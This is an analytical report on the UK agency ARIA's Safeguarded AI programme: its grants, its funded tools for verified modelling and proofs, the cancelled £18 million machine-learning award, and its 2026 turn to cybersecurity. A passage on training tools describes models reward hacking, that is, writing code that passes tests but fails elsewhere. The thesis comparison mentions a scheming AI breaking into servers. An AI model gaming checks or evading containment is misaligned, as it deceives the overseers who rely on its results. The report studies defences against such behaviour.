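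In *Technical Area 2, Phase 2* (2025), ARIA offered £18 million to one organisation. This was its largest single offer, and more than it offered for the theory, the first applications projects and the social research combined.

About half the budget was in second phases, which ARIA could cancel without breaking off a project midway, so the director had room to change course. In November 2025 ARIA decided to put its effort into the TA1 tools, as its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced. Most of the money for TA2 was still unspent at that point. Applicants and teams that had planned for a second phase lost out.

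### Freedom inside the plan and outside it

Funded theorists could choose their problem and method, and change both after talking to the director. ARIA was willing to pay for more than 80% of a senior academic's time, or to let someone early in their career lead a project. Independent researchers led two of the projects, and one was on the philosophy of applied category theory, the mathematics of how structures fit together. ARIA also promised to consider approaches very different from those in the thesis, if they addressed similar problems.

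ARIA limited the projects' goal. It was unlikely to fund work that clashed with a probabilistic or causal approach to modelling, and it required the teams to attend quarterly workshops and steer their projects towards one unified solution. The list of suggested themes was full of category theory and probably influenced the projects too, as at least nine of the 22 project titles refer to category theory or its tools. ARIA had funded many methods, but all 22 projects would suffer if the common language was the wrong goal.

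For most AI safety ideas that did not fit the programme, researchers had to find another funder. In the software call, ARIA ruled out any notion of AI safety without formal quantitative guarantees, so a better way to red-team a chatbot would not have qualified. ARIA also offered opportunity seeds, which could be worth about three times as much as the average theory grant, but its directors controlled funding in the opportunity spaces they had defined. In April 2025, for instance, it was inviting seed proposals on programmable plants.

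In its answers to theory applicants in 2024, ARIA mentioned verified software as a possible application. By August, it had excluded verified software from the applications call, though it considered the area "highly suitable" for a simplified form of the gatekeeper. ARIA explained that AI researchers already believed verified software to be possible and valuable, whereas its mission was to change what people thought possible. It invited specialists to get in touch about harder problems and said it planned a separate call. In 2026, ARIA was offering to fund teams that build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs.

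## What the funded teams produced

The first application projects were due to end in March 2026, and the theorists had until September 2026 to define the common language. By then the teams had built a modelling tool and a proof assistant, found a faster way to train controllers for home energy devices, and interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains. None of these results is the demonstration ARIA described in 2024, in which a controller with a verified limit on risk would outperform rivals without one.

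### Petri nets as a common language

In 2024 ARIA wanted to combine many kinds of mathematical model in one new language. By 2026 the programme was investing in an existing one, the stochastic dynamic coloured Petri net (SDCPN), according to *SDCPNs* (2026) in the ARIA SgAI Notebook, a website where the programme's teams publish working notes. Mariken Everdij and Henk Blom developed SDCPNs at the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory in the early 2000s to estimate the probability of mid-air collisions, which are too rare to measure in tests.

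A Petri net represents a process as tokens that move between places. The notebook's main example is a company that delivers liquid nitrogen to a factory. The tank holds 54 units and starts with 42, and the company orders another 12 whenever the level falls to 15. It can have up to two loads on order at once. Even if both arrive before the factory uses any more, the level reaches only 15 + 24 = 39, so the tank can't overflow. This holds for every possible sequence of events, however fast the factory uses nitrogen.

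A small change to the ordering rule introduces a fault. Suppose the company sends a load after every 8 units the factory draws, and ignores the nitrogen that boils away. If 20 units are left and no delivery is on its way, the factory might draw 7 while 13 boil off. The tank is then empty, so the factory can't draw an eighth unit and the company never sends another load. Software can find this kind of fault, called a deadlock, by exploring the states the model can reach.

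A simple net has no clock, so it can't show whether nitrogen would ever boil off that fast. SDCPNs add four features:

- Each token can carry data, known as its colour, such as the type of gas in a tanker.
- Events happen after random delays, which can depend on that data.
- The data can change continuously according to differential equations, as when pressure builds up in a tank.
- The changes can include random noise, as when the outdoor temperature drifts.

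When the model includes delays, sharing the company's only tanker with a second customer is risky. The first factory's tank loses about 0.96 units an hour, so a reserve of 16 units lasts roughly 17 hours. If the tanker has just left for the other customer, it needs on average 9 hours to get there, 4 to return and 6 to reach the first factory. That total of 19 hours is longer than the reserve lasts.

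All four features use single probabilities and rates, but the 2024 thesis also called for ranges. If the factory drew 1 unit an hour rather than the assumed 0.8, its reserve would last 14 hours instead of 17. A guarantee for a real customer should hold across the plausible range, so the theorists would need to add ranges to the language or find another way to cover them.

SDCPNs are still a sensible choice. HASH, a start-up in the programme, writes on the ARIA SgAI Notebook that they can represent almost any system in which software controls a physical process. But the theory envisaged in the 2024 thesis was to be as influential as the one behind modern databases, and so far the programme has chosen to extend a 20-year-old formalism.

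### Checking what a model implies

HASH leads the work on user interfaces (TA1.3 in the 2024 numbering). Its main contribution to the toolkit is Petrinaut, an open-source program that lets users draw and simulate Petri nets. Petrinaut is the closest the programme has come to the tool ARIA promised under TA1, which would let experts who are not mathematicians model their own systems.

Petrinaut also uses work from one of the 22 theory projects, co-led by Jade Master. In an appeal for further funding, Manifund's *Developing correct-by-construction world models for verification of frontier AI*, Master reported that her team had used £279,000 from ARIA to develop the mathematics of SDCPNs and a first method of checking them, which Petrinaut has adopted.

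This is a Monte Carlo method, which runs a model many times with random numbers. Simulated months of nitrogen deliveries are much cheaper than real ones, so people can run many of them, but as with any test, the result covers only the conditions they tried. Version 1.2 of the 2024 thesis required a deliberate search for the worst cases alongside any such estimate.

Exact checking is difficult because the number of possible states grows quickly as parts are added to a system. A tank that holds a whole number of units from 0 to 54 has 55 states, and ten such tanks have about 250 quadrillion between them. Master's team plans to prove theorems that let people analyse parts of a system separately and then combine the results. This would address a question that participants raised at the programme's first workshop in 2023. The team also wants to write safety requirements in temporal logic, a formal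 language for statements about the order of events, such as "whenever the level falls to 15, a delivery arrives before the tank is empty". The team expects to have theoretical work left when the programme ends in November 2027.

In an applications project at Oxford, Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker set out to provide numerical guarantees for AI that runs business processes. They use PRISM, an established program that calculates exact probabilities from a model instead of estimating them. Suppose an AI system handles invoices. Each time it looks at one, it pays correctly with probability 0.90, asks for more information and tries again with probability 0.09, and pays the wrong person with probability 0.01. The chance p that it eventually pays the wrong person satisfies p = 0.01 + 0.09p, so p is about 0.011. This is slightly higher than the 1% risk of a single look because the system looks at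 some invoices more than once.

The method suits business processes with a limited number of steps. The hard part is probably finding the 0.01, because it describes how an AI system behaves on documents it hasn't seen yet. At the start of the project, the University of Oxford announced that the team would test automated systems against safety benchmarks and work with industry, but that announcement isn't evidence of how well the method worked.

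### A proof that contains the whole calculation

Amar Hadzihasanovic of Tallinn University of Technology and Alex Kavvos of the University of Bristol each led a theory project. Together they built alifib, a proof assistant, which is software for writing proofs that a computer checks. People can try it in a web browser.

Even after a program is proved correct, people usually still have to trust the compiler and the machine that runs it. The alifib system represents each run of a program as a mathematical object and checks it step by step. If the only rule is that "ab" may become "ba", alifib can turn "abab" into "bbaa" in three swaps, and it stores a diagram of all three along with the result. Given 57 × (12 + 30), it returns a record of the entire calculation, ending with the result, 2,394.

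The ARIA SgAI Notebook connects this to the programme's concern with what a system did rather than what its designers meant it to do. AI agents can use alifib too, and a small kernel checks every step they suggest, as the 2024 thesis proposed for proof certificates.

That makes alifib a good small-scale demonstration of one of the programme's central ideas. But its published examples are arithmetic and pure mathematics, which are a long way from a proof about a power station. Its developers' paper was still under review when the notebook described it.

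### Neural controllers for the electricity grid

SAGEflex, the Oxford project on the British grid, produced the most detailed experimental results. It deals with the millions of heat pumps, batteries and other home devices that could help balance supply and demand. No central computer could easily collect data from all of them and send back instructions in time. In *GradMAP*, Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn (2026) gave each home its own small neural network, which controls one device without communicating with the others. *ARIA SAGEflex*, the project page of Morstyn's laboratory, PSAL Oxford, lists the method among the project's main outputs.

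Every 15 minutes, a home's neural network receives eight numbers, including the time, the electricity price, the state of the home's device and the voltage at its connection. From these, it calculates how much power the home should use or supply. All the coordination between homes comes from training. A computer simulates the homes on a model of the local power network, works out how a small change in each home's power would affect every voltage, and adjusts the neural networks to reduce costs. The penalty for exceeding the voltage limits increases for as long as the homes keep exceeding them.

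Calculating these effects is slow, so Zhou and colleagues use each result for 80 rounds of adjustment instead of one. Each result is accurate only near the decisions it was calculated for, so the method also penalises a network for moving too far from its previous decisions. The method trained networks three to five times faster than its closest rival, and training 1,000 networks took 15 minutes on one graphics processor.

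Zhou and colleagues tested the method on a standard model of a network with 334 batteries, 333 heat pumps and 333 generators. They trained it on 12 months of real data on household demand, weather and British electricity prices, then tested it on the following January. Over that month, the method cost about 12% less than a baseline in which batteries stayed idle, heat pumps kept rooms at a fixed temperature, and generators always ran at full power.

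Leaving generators at full power whatever the price of electricity is an easy baseline to beat, so the 12% is a poor guide to the savings over a competent operator. It is more impressive that GradMAP did well on both cost and safety against the other methods in the comparison. These were all learning methods, two of which the team had built by adapting earlier work.

The voltage results are more relevant to ARIA's aims. The voltage should stay within 5% of its nominal value. On one test day, it rose to 8.6% above nominal when the team had trained the networks without the voltage penalty, and to just under 6%, still over the limit, with the penalty. The penalty cut the excess by about three-quarters and raised the day's costs by 6%, from $4,452 to $4,724.

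Under the 2024 design, a specification that required the voltage to stay within 5% would rule out this controller, because it breaks that limit on a test day and so could not be proved to always obey it. GradMAP trains its networks on an explicit physical model, which is part of what the design requires, but Zhou and colleagues rely on simulated tests, whereas ARIA wanted proof.

The networks are tiny, with 16 neurons in a single hidden layer, so their size is less of an obstacle to a proof than a chatbot's would be. But each home reacts to the local voltage, which depends on what the other homes do, so a proof for one home has to assume something about the others. If each home's proof assumes that the others keep the voltage within limits, someone still has to show that all these assumptions hold at once.

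ARIA funded theorists to work on certificates for such systems. Mirco Giacobbe at Birmingham led a project on supermartingale certificates (the kind of danger score in the earlier grid example) for requirements written in temporal logic, and Alessandro Abate at Oxford led one on certifying AI agents. Applying their methods to a controller like GradMAP's would test whether the theory can be used in the applications. SAGEflex planned to connect its software to ARIA's gatekeeper workflow, but that became much harder when ARIA cancelled the machine-learning award that would have funded much of the workflow.

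The team's other main output was a study of how AI data centres could help steady the grid. A controller would quickly reduce the power a data centre's processors use when supply falls short.

### What drug companies wanted

In 2025 HASH led SAILS, a project on pharmaceutical supply chains. The team held more than 100 interviews with over 80 professionals at more than 40 companies, and published its findings in *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*. It also built mathematical models of supply chain processes, with help from Oxford and other teams in the programme, and generated artificial data to test them.

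Drug supply chains looked like a strong test case because many products are ruined if they get too warm. HASH cites an estimate that such failures cost the industry more than $35 billion a year. Its report proposes six uses for AI, from choosing suppliers to planning new factories. In one, an AI system would predict that a shipment was about to get too warm and reroute it or hold it in cold storage.

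The interviews offer some support for the claim that nobody would really use these systems, which ARIA set out to refute under TA3 in the 2024 numbering. Many of the professionals did not want full automation in the near term and preferred to approve or change each decision themselves. They also described more basic obstacles that a proof certificate does not solve. Important decisions often depended on knowledge that experts had never written down, data sat in separate systems, and suppliers might not be able or willing to share theirs.

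But the interviews also supported ARIA's view that assurance matters. When an AI system could not explain a recommendation, staff often repeated the analysis by hand, even if the system rarely made mistakes, so the AI added to their work. A certificate might let staff stop repeating the analysis, provided they trusted the model behind it. The companies interviewed had agreed to discuss AI with a start-up, so they were probably keener on it than most, and the barriers may be higher elsewhere.

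HASH therefore proposed a gradual route. A company would first bring its data together and document how it makes decisions, then add monitoring and predictions. AI would recommend actions only after that, and would carry out some of them in the last stage. HASH argues that the early stages are valuable on their own. The plan is practical, but much of the early benefit would come from better data and ordinary software, so a successful pilot would not necessarily be evidence that guaranteed safe AI works.

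The report's safety requirements also show how much work remains on specifications. One forbids the system from recommending any action that increases the risk of a shipment getting too warm. If the current route has a 2.0% risk, the system could not recommend a faster one with a 2.1% risk, even if the faster route would reach a hospital before it ran out of medicine. The people who run the supply chain would have to decide how much extra risk is acceptable to prevent a shortage and specify it formally.

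HASH planned pilots with multinational firms for 2026. According to its report, their aims include testing whether the proposed systems are feasible and safe. The report describes no certified controller in use. ARIA says on its programme page that the team is working with industrial partners, and that ARIA was considering extensions for a few first-phase applications teams that had made exceptional progress. HASH has since become responsible for applying the programme's tools in industry, under TA2 in the 2026 numbering.

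### One platform, several languages

The research laboratory Ink & Switch is building a platform on which the programme's teams could bring together their modelling and simulation software, as described in its *Introducing GAIOS* (November 2025). The platform controls who can see shared documents and tracks changes to them, which gives the teams the version control that the 2024 thesis called for.

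GAIOS can hold different teams' models side by side, which is easier to achieve than the common language ARIA asked its theorists to define. Proving anything about the models together still depends on that language.

The funded projects have moved only part of the way to a common language. The supply chain work and Master's theory both use SDCPNs, but the SAGEflex team wrote GradMAP's training software in JAX, a general library for numerical computing, and alifib has its own language. This may not matter for alifib, which serves a different purpose. It matters more for the grid, because power networks were one of ARIA's leading examples of where the common language would be used. Translating a model from JAX by hand would be slow and could introduce mistakes.

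### What the money added

Grantees rarely start from nothing, so it would be wrong to credit ARIA with everything they produced.

| Output | What came before | What ARIA's programme added |
|---|---|---|
| GradMAP | Morstyn had co-written a paper on AI coordination of home energy devices by 2022 | A faster training method and tests with 1,000 devices |
| SAILS report | HASH was already building a platform for business data | Interviews across the drug industry and models of its processes |
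| Petrinaut | SDCPNs were about 20 years old | Development of the tool for safety work, and a theory team's method of checking models |
| Master's checking method | She had worked on Petri nets and on combining proofs | A new company, a larger team and a method for SDCPNs |
| alifib | Its mathematics grew out of work from the early 1990s and Hadzihasanovic's own book | Funding for the theory projects that both main developers led |
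| GAIOS | Ink & Switch had a similar project called Patchwork | A shared platform for the programme, and faster work on access control |

The programme's part in Petrinaut is uncertain. In a post on the ARIA SgAI Notebook, HASH describes it as developed within Safeguarded AI, but on its own website HASH calls it "parallel work" that also feeds into the programme. Both descriptions could be true if HASH pays for some of the work itself. In that case, ARIA has got more for its money but has a weaker claim to have caused the result.

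The case for directed funding is strongest where the teams worked together. A start-up selling business software and a theorist who could check Petri nets of a drug supply chain had little reason to look for each other. They met because ARIA was funding both. GradMAP, by contrast, continues research that Morstyn could plausibly have pursued with an ordinary grant.

So far, the teams mostly describe one another as the users of their tools. HASH runs Petrinaut in its commercial platform, Petrinaut uses Master's method, and the programme's teams are the intended users of GAIOS. HASH offers its platform free to the companies in its pilots, which helps it learn what they need but doesn't show that anyone would pay. Nearly all of these accounts come from ARIA or the teams themselves, so a pilot that an outside company evaluated and chose to continue would be much better evidence than anything they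 have published.

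## The cancelled £18 million machine-learning award, 2025

ARIA reserved the work of building the AI at the centre of the 2024 design for TA2 (machine learning, in the 2024 numbering), not for any of these teams. It planned to give a single organisation £18 million to do it, but cancelled the competition before choosing a winner.

### The organisation ARIA wanted

The winner had to be a non-profit in the UK, either a new body or a new affiliate of an existing institution. It would fine-tune the AI that the gatekeeper workflow needed and keep it in what ARIA called "a secure production facility", releasing only narrower products, such as a grid controller with its proof. ARIA set the organisation four technical objectives to pursue together. World modelling, safety verification and policy training (ARIA's term for training the controllers) match steps in the gatekeeper workflow. The fourth,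 coherent reasoning, meant finding fast ways to draw correct conclusions from a world model when exact calculation would take too long, for instance by training a neural network to steer an exact search algorithm towards the answer.

Because people could misuse the technology, ARIA wanted a board whose sole mission was to ensure that the organisation developed and released it in the interests of humanity. Each release, whether a scientific paper, a commercial licence or model weights, would need a review.

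ARIA barred companies and universities from running the work directly because it did not expect them to meet its standards of governance and security, but either could set up an affiliate with its own board and legal structure. ARIA gave the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical research centre in London, as an example of what a university might help create.

ARIA's questions to applicants were unusually detailed. It asked how they would make non-profit status as permanent as possible, choose and replace board members, stop a spin-off or an exclusive licence from diverting inventions from the mission, and pay for enough computing power without weakening the governance. ARIA had originally called for secrecy by default. By 2025 it still required a secure site, and cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, but it let applicants propose their own rules on patents and publication.

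The rest of the programme was also meant to depend on TA2. The organisation would sign off the requirements for the TA1 software by May 2026 and supply the AI assistants that the interfaces needed. The applications teams would build their products on its workflow. The organisation would take over maintenance of the programme's code in late summer 2027.

That was a lot to ask of a body that might not exist until the start of 2026. With ARIA's £18 million and at least £3.6 million it had to raise elsewhere, it would have had about £10.8 million a year for two years. It would also have depended on someone else for the frontier model, so it could have been independent only in how it used the technology.

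### Two phases and a late start

ARIA split the competition into two phases so that more teams could afford to prepare a serious proposal. *Request for EOI TA2* (2024), ARIA's call for expressions of interest, gave 2024 as the planned opening date for phase 1, but ARIA later moved it to 2025.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | ARIA invites expressions of interest |
| 2 April 2025 | Phase 1 opens, with £1 million for up to five teams |
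| 25 June 2025 | Phase 2 opens, with £18 million for one organisation |
| 17 August 2025 | Last day for other teams to send a short proposal and ask for a meeting |
| 1 October 2025 | Deadline for phase 2 applications |
| 17 November 2025 | Planned date for telling applicants the result |
| 28 November 2025 | ARIA announces the cancellation |

In phase 1, ARIA paid teams of one or two full-time staff to spend 3.5 months writing an application for phase 2, which they could discuss with Dalrymple and Bengio in at least two meetings. ARIA reported funding "a handful" of teams. Two awards listed in ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) fit this description, although ARIA does not label them as TA2. In July 2025 the programme gave £99,975 to the Manufacturing Technology Centre, an industrial research organisation, and £106,750 to Recursive Safeguarding, a small company, for three months each. If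 these were phase 1 awards, each was about half of the £200,000 that each of five teams could have received, and the teams had 11 or 12 weeks before the deadline instead of 15.

The full application ran to 30 to 50 pages, with up to 10 for the technical questions and up to 40 for the organisational ones. Applicants also needed evidence that other funders would contribute the £3.6 million if ARIA chose them, and ideally letters from researchers who had agreed to join.

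### The decision to stop

ARIA announced the cancellation on 28 November, eight weeks after the deadline for applications, by publishing an interview with Dalrymple. He recalled that it had not occurred to him that ARIA could abandon the selection "so close to applications closing", so ARIA probably made the decision around the end of September.

In Dalrymple's account, he mentioned to Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, and to ARIA's chief technology officer that they would more likely than not select no team. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple realised that he could, and quickly agreed. They called Ilan Gur, the chief executive at the time, who told them to go ahead.

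Dalrymple said he was grateful that ARIA let him move so quickly. But he had already concluded that the award would probably come to nothing, and he still planned to complete the selection until a colleague asked a casual question. His account does not mention Bengio, whom ARIA had recruited partly to advise on TA2.

ARIA had warned applicants that it might fund nobody if it lacked enough confidence in any team. Dalrymple gave a different reason for the cancellation. He thought a dedicated team had become much less valuable because he expected many of the skills it would develop to "come online soon by default". Applicants could reduce the risk ARIA had warned about by writing better proposals, but they could do nothing about this one.

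Unfunded applicants probably lost the most. A team that prepared its application as carefully as the funded teams would have spent between 3.5 and 7 months of staff time, worth perhaps £100,000 judging by the two July awards. It would also have asked donors and future colleagues for promises that were of no use after the cancellation. ARIA's announcement doesn't give the number of applicants, quote any of them or mention compensation.

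### How fast the models were improving

Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected. As evidence he pointed to METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the source of the chart in the interview, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

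The table compares that trend, starting from a model released in February 2025, with METR's estimates in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026).

| Model | Released | Seven-month trend (minutes) | METR's 2026 estimate (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 (starting point) | 60 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 109 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 146 | 320 |

In March 2026 METR found a fault in its method and cut its figures for recent models by up to 20%, but even after a full 20% cut both later models are far above the old trend. Dalrymple had weaker evidence in the autumn of 2025. METR's first estimate for GPT-5, in August 2025, was 137 minutes, with a margin of error from about one hour to more than four. That was above the trend, but the gap was too small to be sure from one model, which is presumably why he relied on four or five in a row.

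Later results have supported him. By May 2026 METR put the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, three times the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 and the most its tests could reliably measure.

Over the award's planned two years, the horizon would grow about 11-fold if it doubled every seven months, or 64-fold if it doubled every four. An organisation that fine-tunes a model has to outperform the general models available when it finishes. ARIA had anticipated this problem and asked applicants to test off-the-shelf tools first, then predict how much their own work and general AI progress would improve the results.

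Suppose that an ordinary model can prove 20% of a set of safety properties, and the applicants expect to reach 80% by the end of 2027. The grant adds 50 percentage points if general progress would have reached 30% without them, but only 10 if it would have reached 70%. Dalrymple judged that TA2 had moved from something like the first case to something like the second.

### Which skills arrived by default

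METR's tasks are about software, whereas TA2 had four objectives, and METR's results apply best to finding proofs. A 50% success rate can be acceptable there, even for safety work, because a proof checker rejects the failures. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success, the chance that ten in a row fail is 1 in 1,024.

AI companies had their own reasons to improve at finding proofs. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren et al., 2025) reported that a freely available model proved 89% of the problems in the miniF2F test set, compared with the 63% Ammann had reported only a few months earlier. The model solved only 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a harder set from university competitions. The paper came out in April 2025, two months before ARIA opened phase 2, so some of the evidence for cancelling was available before most applicants began work.

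Progress since then has been rapid. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an AI model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many included proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI cautioned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. An £18 million public grant is no longer needed to show that AI can write long formal proofs.

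There is much less reason to think the other skills would arrive by default. If an AI system drafts ten models of a power grid and half are wrong, no small trusted program can pick out the good ones, because a model's correctness depends on how the real grid behaves. General AI models can help by reading papers and writing code. ARIA cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job that would take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. But the original toolkit defined the correct answers in that test, and a new grid model has no original to match.

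Policy training depends even more on specialist work. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to build general assistants and coding tools, but less obvious reasons to train small controllers that provably stay within a voltage limit. SAGEflex's neural networks broke their limit on a test day. A better chatbot might help the engineers find a better training method, but it would not fix the problem directly.

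In 2026 ARIA is more cautious than the phrase "by default" suggests. It argues that people's ability to verify software has not kept pace with AI's ability to write it, and that finding an exact proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be feasible. It hopes to rely on neural certificates, where AI learns a danger score like the one in the grid example, and has included support for them in the TA1 software. ARIA is therefore still paying, through another part of the programme, for work close to one of TA2's objectives.

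Dalrymple also planned to help AI models gain the missing skills by offering AI companies the programme's open-source tools, with examples such as a verified firewall. The companies are always looking for difficult tasks to train on. Models in training often learn to "reward hack", which means scoring well without doing the job, for instance by writing code that passes the tests but fails everywhere else. A proof checker is much harder to fool. If the companies used the tools, their next models would be better at formal proof and ARIA would not have to train any itself. This is a cheaper way to influence AI than a new institution, but the companies have no obligation to take part.

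### A correction, a saving or a loss

Correcting course cost ARIA little. It had offered up to £1 million for phase 1, about 5% of its planned TA2 funding, and the £18 million was still available for the TA1 tools.

ARIA was also lucky that Phase 1 opened several months late. If it had opened in late 2024, as ARIA first intended, the same timetable would have produced a winner in the summer of 2025. ARIA would then probably have committed the money before some of the models that changed Dalrymple's mind had come out, and stopping would have meant closing a new organisation with staff and donors. Still, ARIA could have acted sooner. Its April call included the right question, which ARIA could have tried to answer before inviting teams to spend the summer on applications. By cancelling the selection, ARIA also gave up the chance to compare the teams' forecasts with Dalrymple's.

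The money looks unnecessary for finding proofs, where commercial progress was about to overtake anything a small organisation could do. Nobody knows what the organisation would have achieved in modelling or in training certified controllers, because it never got to try. The cancellation therefore does not prove that the money was never needed. ARIA's test for funding was whether a capability was unlikely to come about without its support. In 2024 it was reasonable to think that all four objectives met this test, but by late 2025 that was reasonable for perhaps two of them.

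Dalrymple's explanation also leaves out most of what ARIA had asked applicants to write about. It concerns only what AI can do, but applicants had up to four times as many pages for governance, security and funding as for the research. ARIA had excluded companies from TA2 because it did not expect their governance to be good enough, and faster progress at those companies does not change that. A company that owns a powerful model decides who may use it and on what terms. When OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts, it had not released the model that wrote them, so other researchers could check the results but could not use the model on a power grid.

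A good reply is that ARIA wanted strict governance because TA2 would create dangerous capabilities, and an organisation that creates none has less to guard. ARIA also said in 2026, when it dropped the second phase of applications, that progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. If anyone can get such AI elsewhere, the public gains little from a careful non-profit that restricts access to its own version.

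That reply addresses secrecy, but the organisation had other purposes. ARIA wanted it to share safety information with similar bodies abroad, so that countries would feel less pressure to race, and to be a lasting centre of expertise in the UK. A commercial model does neither. However, it is unclear whether a new body with £10.8 million a year would have had much influence on companies that spend far more, so the loss is easy to overstate.

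ARIA had planned to hand the programme's code to the TA2 organisation in 2027. Its 2026 thesis lists who will maintain and govern the tools after the programme ends as an open question.

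## A new director, a second thesis and the turn to cybersecurity, 2026

When ARIA cancelled the machine-learning award in November 2025, its applications teams lost the gatekeeper workflow they were going to build on. ARIA reviewed the rest of the programme over the winter. Early in 2026 it dropped the planned second phase of TA3 (applications, in the 2024 numbering), worth about £8 million, and made cybersecurity the main focus of its applications work.

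By then Dalrymple openly doubted the timetable. In January 2026 he told the Guardian that the science needed to show that advanced AI systems are reliable would probably not arrive in time. He was still directing a £59 million programme to develop that science. His warning also helps to explain the change of course. If nobody can prove in time that powerful AI systems are safe, public money may do more good by strengthening whatever those systems, or people misusing them, could attack.

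### The handover

Dalrymple became the programme's technical adviser that spring, and Nora Ammann succeeded him as director. He had led the programme for almost three years, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (30 April 2026). Directors usually serve three years, and ARIA can extend the term by two, but he stepped down with about 20 months of the programme left. ARIA describes the move as his own decision.

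Nora Ammann had left her job as director of PIBBSS, a small AI safety research organisation, to work under Dalrymple as technical specialist. ARIA argues that a fixed term makes directors decisive, and that a successor brings a new network and new ideas. It reassured the funded teams that Ammann had "effectively been running" the programme alongside Dalrymple, and that TA1's contracts, funding and objectives would stay the same.

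Both points are reasonable, but the second weakens the first. Ammann knew the teams and could start at once, which mattered with so little time left. She had also publicly defended the approach against its critics, so the handover did not bring in anyone who might have asked whether the remaining money should be spent elsewhere.

### Two theses compared

Ammann published the second thesis in May 2026. In it, ARIA says it rewrote the thesis because AI had improved faster than it expected and an international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely to arrive in time. The original strategic argument depended on that consensus, because a developer gains from the safe route only if its rivals take it too. ARIA now aims for "societal resilience", meaning that essential systems keep working when someone attacks them or something fails.

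| | 2024 thesis | 2026 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Main worry | Powerful AI systems cause a catastrophe while their developers race | AI produces software, and attacks on software, faster than people can check or repair it |
| Route to safety | A demonstration persuades rivals to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers | Verified systems protect their owners and users, whatever rivals do |
| What to prove first | That an AI controller acts safely in a model of its surroundings | That software and hardware behave as specified |
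| Role of AI | Specialised models, which one non-profit body would train in secrecy | Any available models, working in large numbers |
| First applications | Physical systems such as power grids | Cybersecurity, with physical systems to follow |
| Main users of the formal language | Human experts with AI assistants | AI agents, with people checking the specifications and assumptions |

The largest change is in what ARIA wants to prove. In 2024 the programme treated the AI system as untrusted and aimed to use proofs to keep it within limits. In 2026 AI agents do much of the proving, and the proofs are about ordinary software, whoever wrote it. Verifying a web server does not make it safer to run a scheming AI there, but it would be harder for the AI to break into other people's servers if they were verified.

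Much of the older design remains as a later stage. Ammann still wants one formal framework for systems that mix software, physics and chance, and it must handle both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. The possible applications still include a main controller, a runtime monitor, a backup controller and a baseline in which the controller does nothing, which is a poor fit for a power grid.

The theory has, if anything, become more ambitious. Many verification tools assume that a system has a finite number of states. ARIA wants to require only that the set of states be σ-compact, meaning that a sequence of compact pieces covers it. A tank's possible temperatures meet this condition because the ranges from −1 to 1 degrees, −2 to 2 degrees and so on eventually include every value. ARIA hopes that category theory will let Petri nets, electronic circuits and other kinds of diagram share this framework.

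### A database that accepts only proofs

TA1 (tooling, in the 2026 numbering) is the part of the programme that builds the "mathematical assurance toolkit". Existing proof software is designed for people, who write text files and check them one at a time. ARIA wants to redesign it for thousands of AI agents working at once. Agents would write to a shared database of programs, specifications and proofs, which would accept a change only if it came with a valid proof.

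Suppose a water company uses such a database to model a tank. The specification limits the flow into the tank to 100 litres a minute. Two pumps fill it, with limits of 40 and 30 litres a minute. One AI agent, working on its own copy, raises the first pump's limit to 60 and proves that the new total of 90 meets the specification. Another agent, working on another copy, raises the second pump's limit to 50 and proves the same for its own total, also 90. Each change is correct on its own, but together they allow 110 litres a minute, which exceeds the limit.

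Ordinary version control compares text and would probably merge the two changes without a warning, because they affect different lines of a file. In ARIA's design, a merge is itself a change that needs a proof. The database would reject the merged version, identify the rule it breaks and record the failed attempt, and the agents could then try something else. A part of the database describing the company's vans would not need checking again, because the pumps do not affect it.

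Two other features concern speed. Each agent works on a local copy, so it doesn't have to wait for the others or for a distant server. The proof checker runs many checks in parallel, close to the AI model that proposes the steps. Quick feedback matters a lot because an AI prover makes a great many wrong guesses.

ARIA claims that any theorem in the database would be true, as long as the checker and the axioms are sound. That condition matters because people also supply assumptions about the world. If one engineer assumes that a pump never exceeds 50 litres a minute, and another enters a reading of 60, the two statements contradict each other. In standard logic, anything can be proved from a contradiction, including that the tank is safe. An AI system that searches hard enough may well find such a proof.

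Part of TA1 therefore aims to help people examine the specifications and assumptions. In the tank example, an auditing tool might show a reviewer that two idle pumps also satisfy the rule. She would then notice that nobody had required the tank to receive any water. Other tools would show where an assumption came from, or direct people to the few decisions that need their attention.

This division of labour is sensible, but people still have to approve the specifications, however fast the proving gets. If AI agents produce verified software a hundred times faster, people will have a hundred times as many specifications to approve, unless one specification can serve many systems. ARIA hopes a small team can supervise a much larger number of agents. The published description of the database is a list of desired features that ARIA calls its "current thinking", and by then the programme had 19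 months left.

Regulators and others who had no part in verifying a system also have to be convinced of the result. Ammann had already proposed cryptography for this in her reply to critics. ARIA now points to methods such as zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a statement is true without revealing why, but it accepts that adapting them to systems of this size needs more research.

### What HACMS proved, and what it cost

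ARIA's main evidence that the cybersecurity work is possible is HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), Fisher's earlier programme at DARPA. Between 2012 and 2017 its teams built verified flight-control software for a helicopter and other vehicles, and expert red teams could not break it, as Ammann recounts in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*.

This test is much better evidence than a benchmark because the attackers were skilled and motivated and the software controlled real vehicles. It shows that a specification can be good enough for a proof to be useful against people trying to get round it. But such a test cannot show that an attack was impossible. The vehicles' designers could also choose which components to verify, and few companies build systems so carefully from the start.

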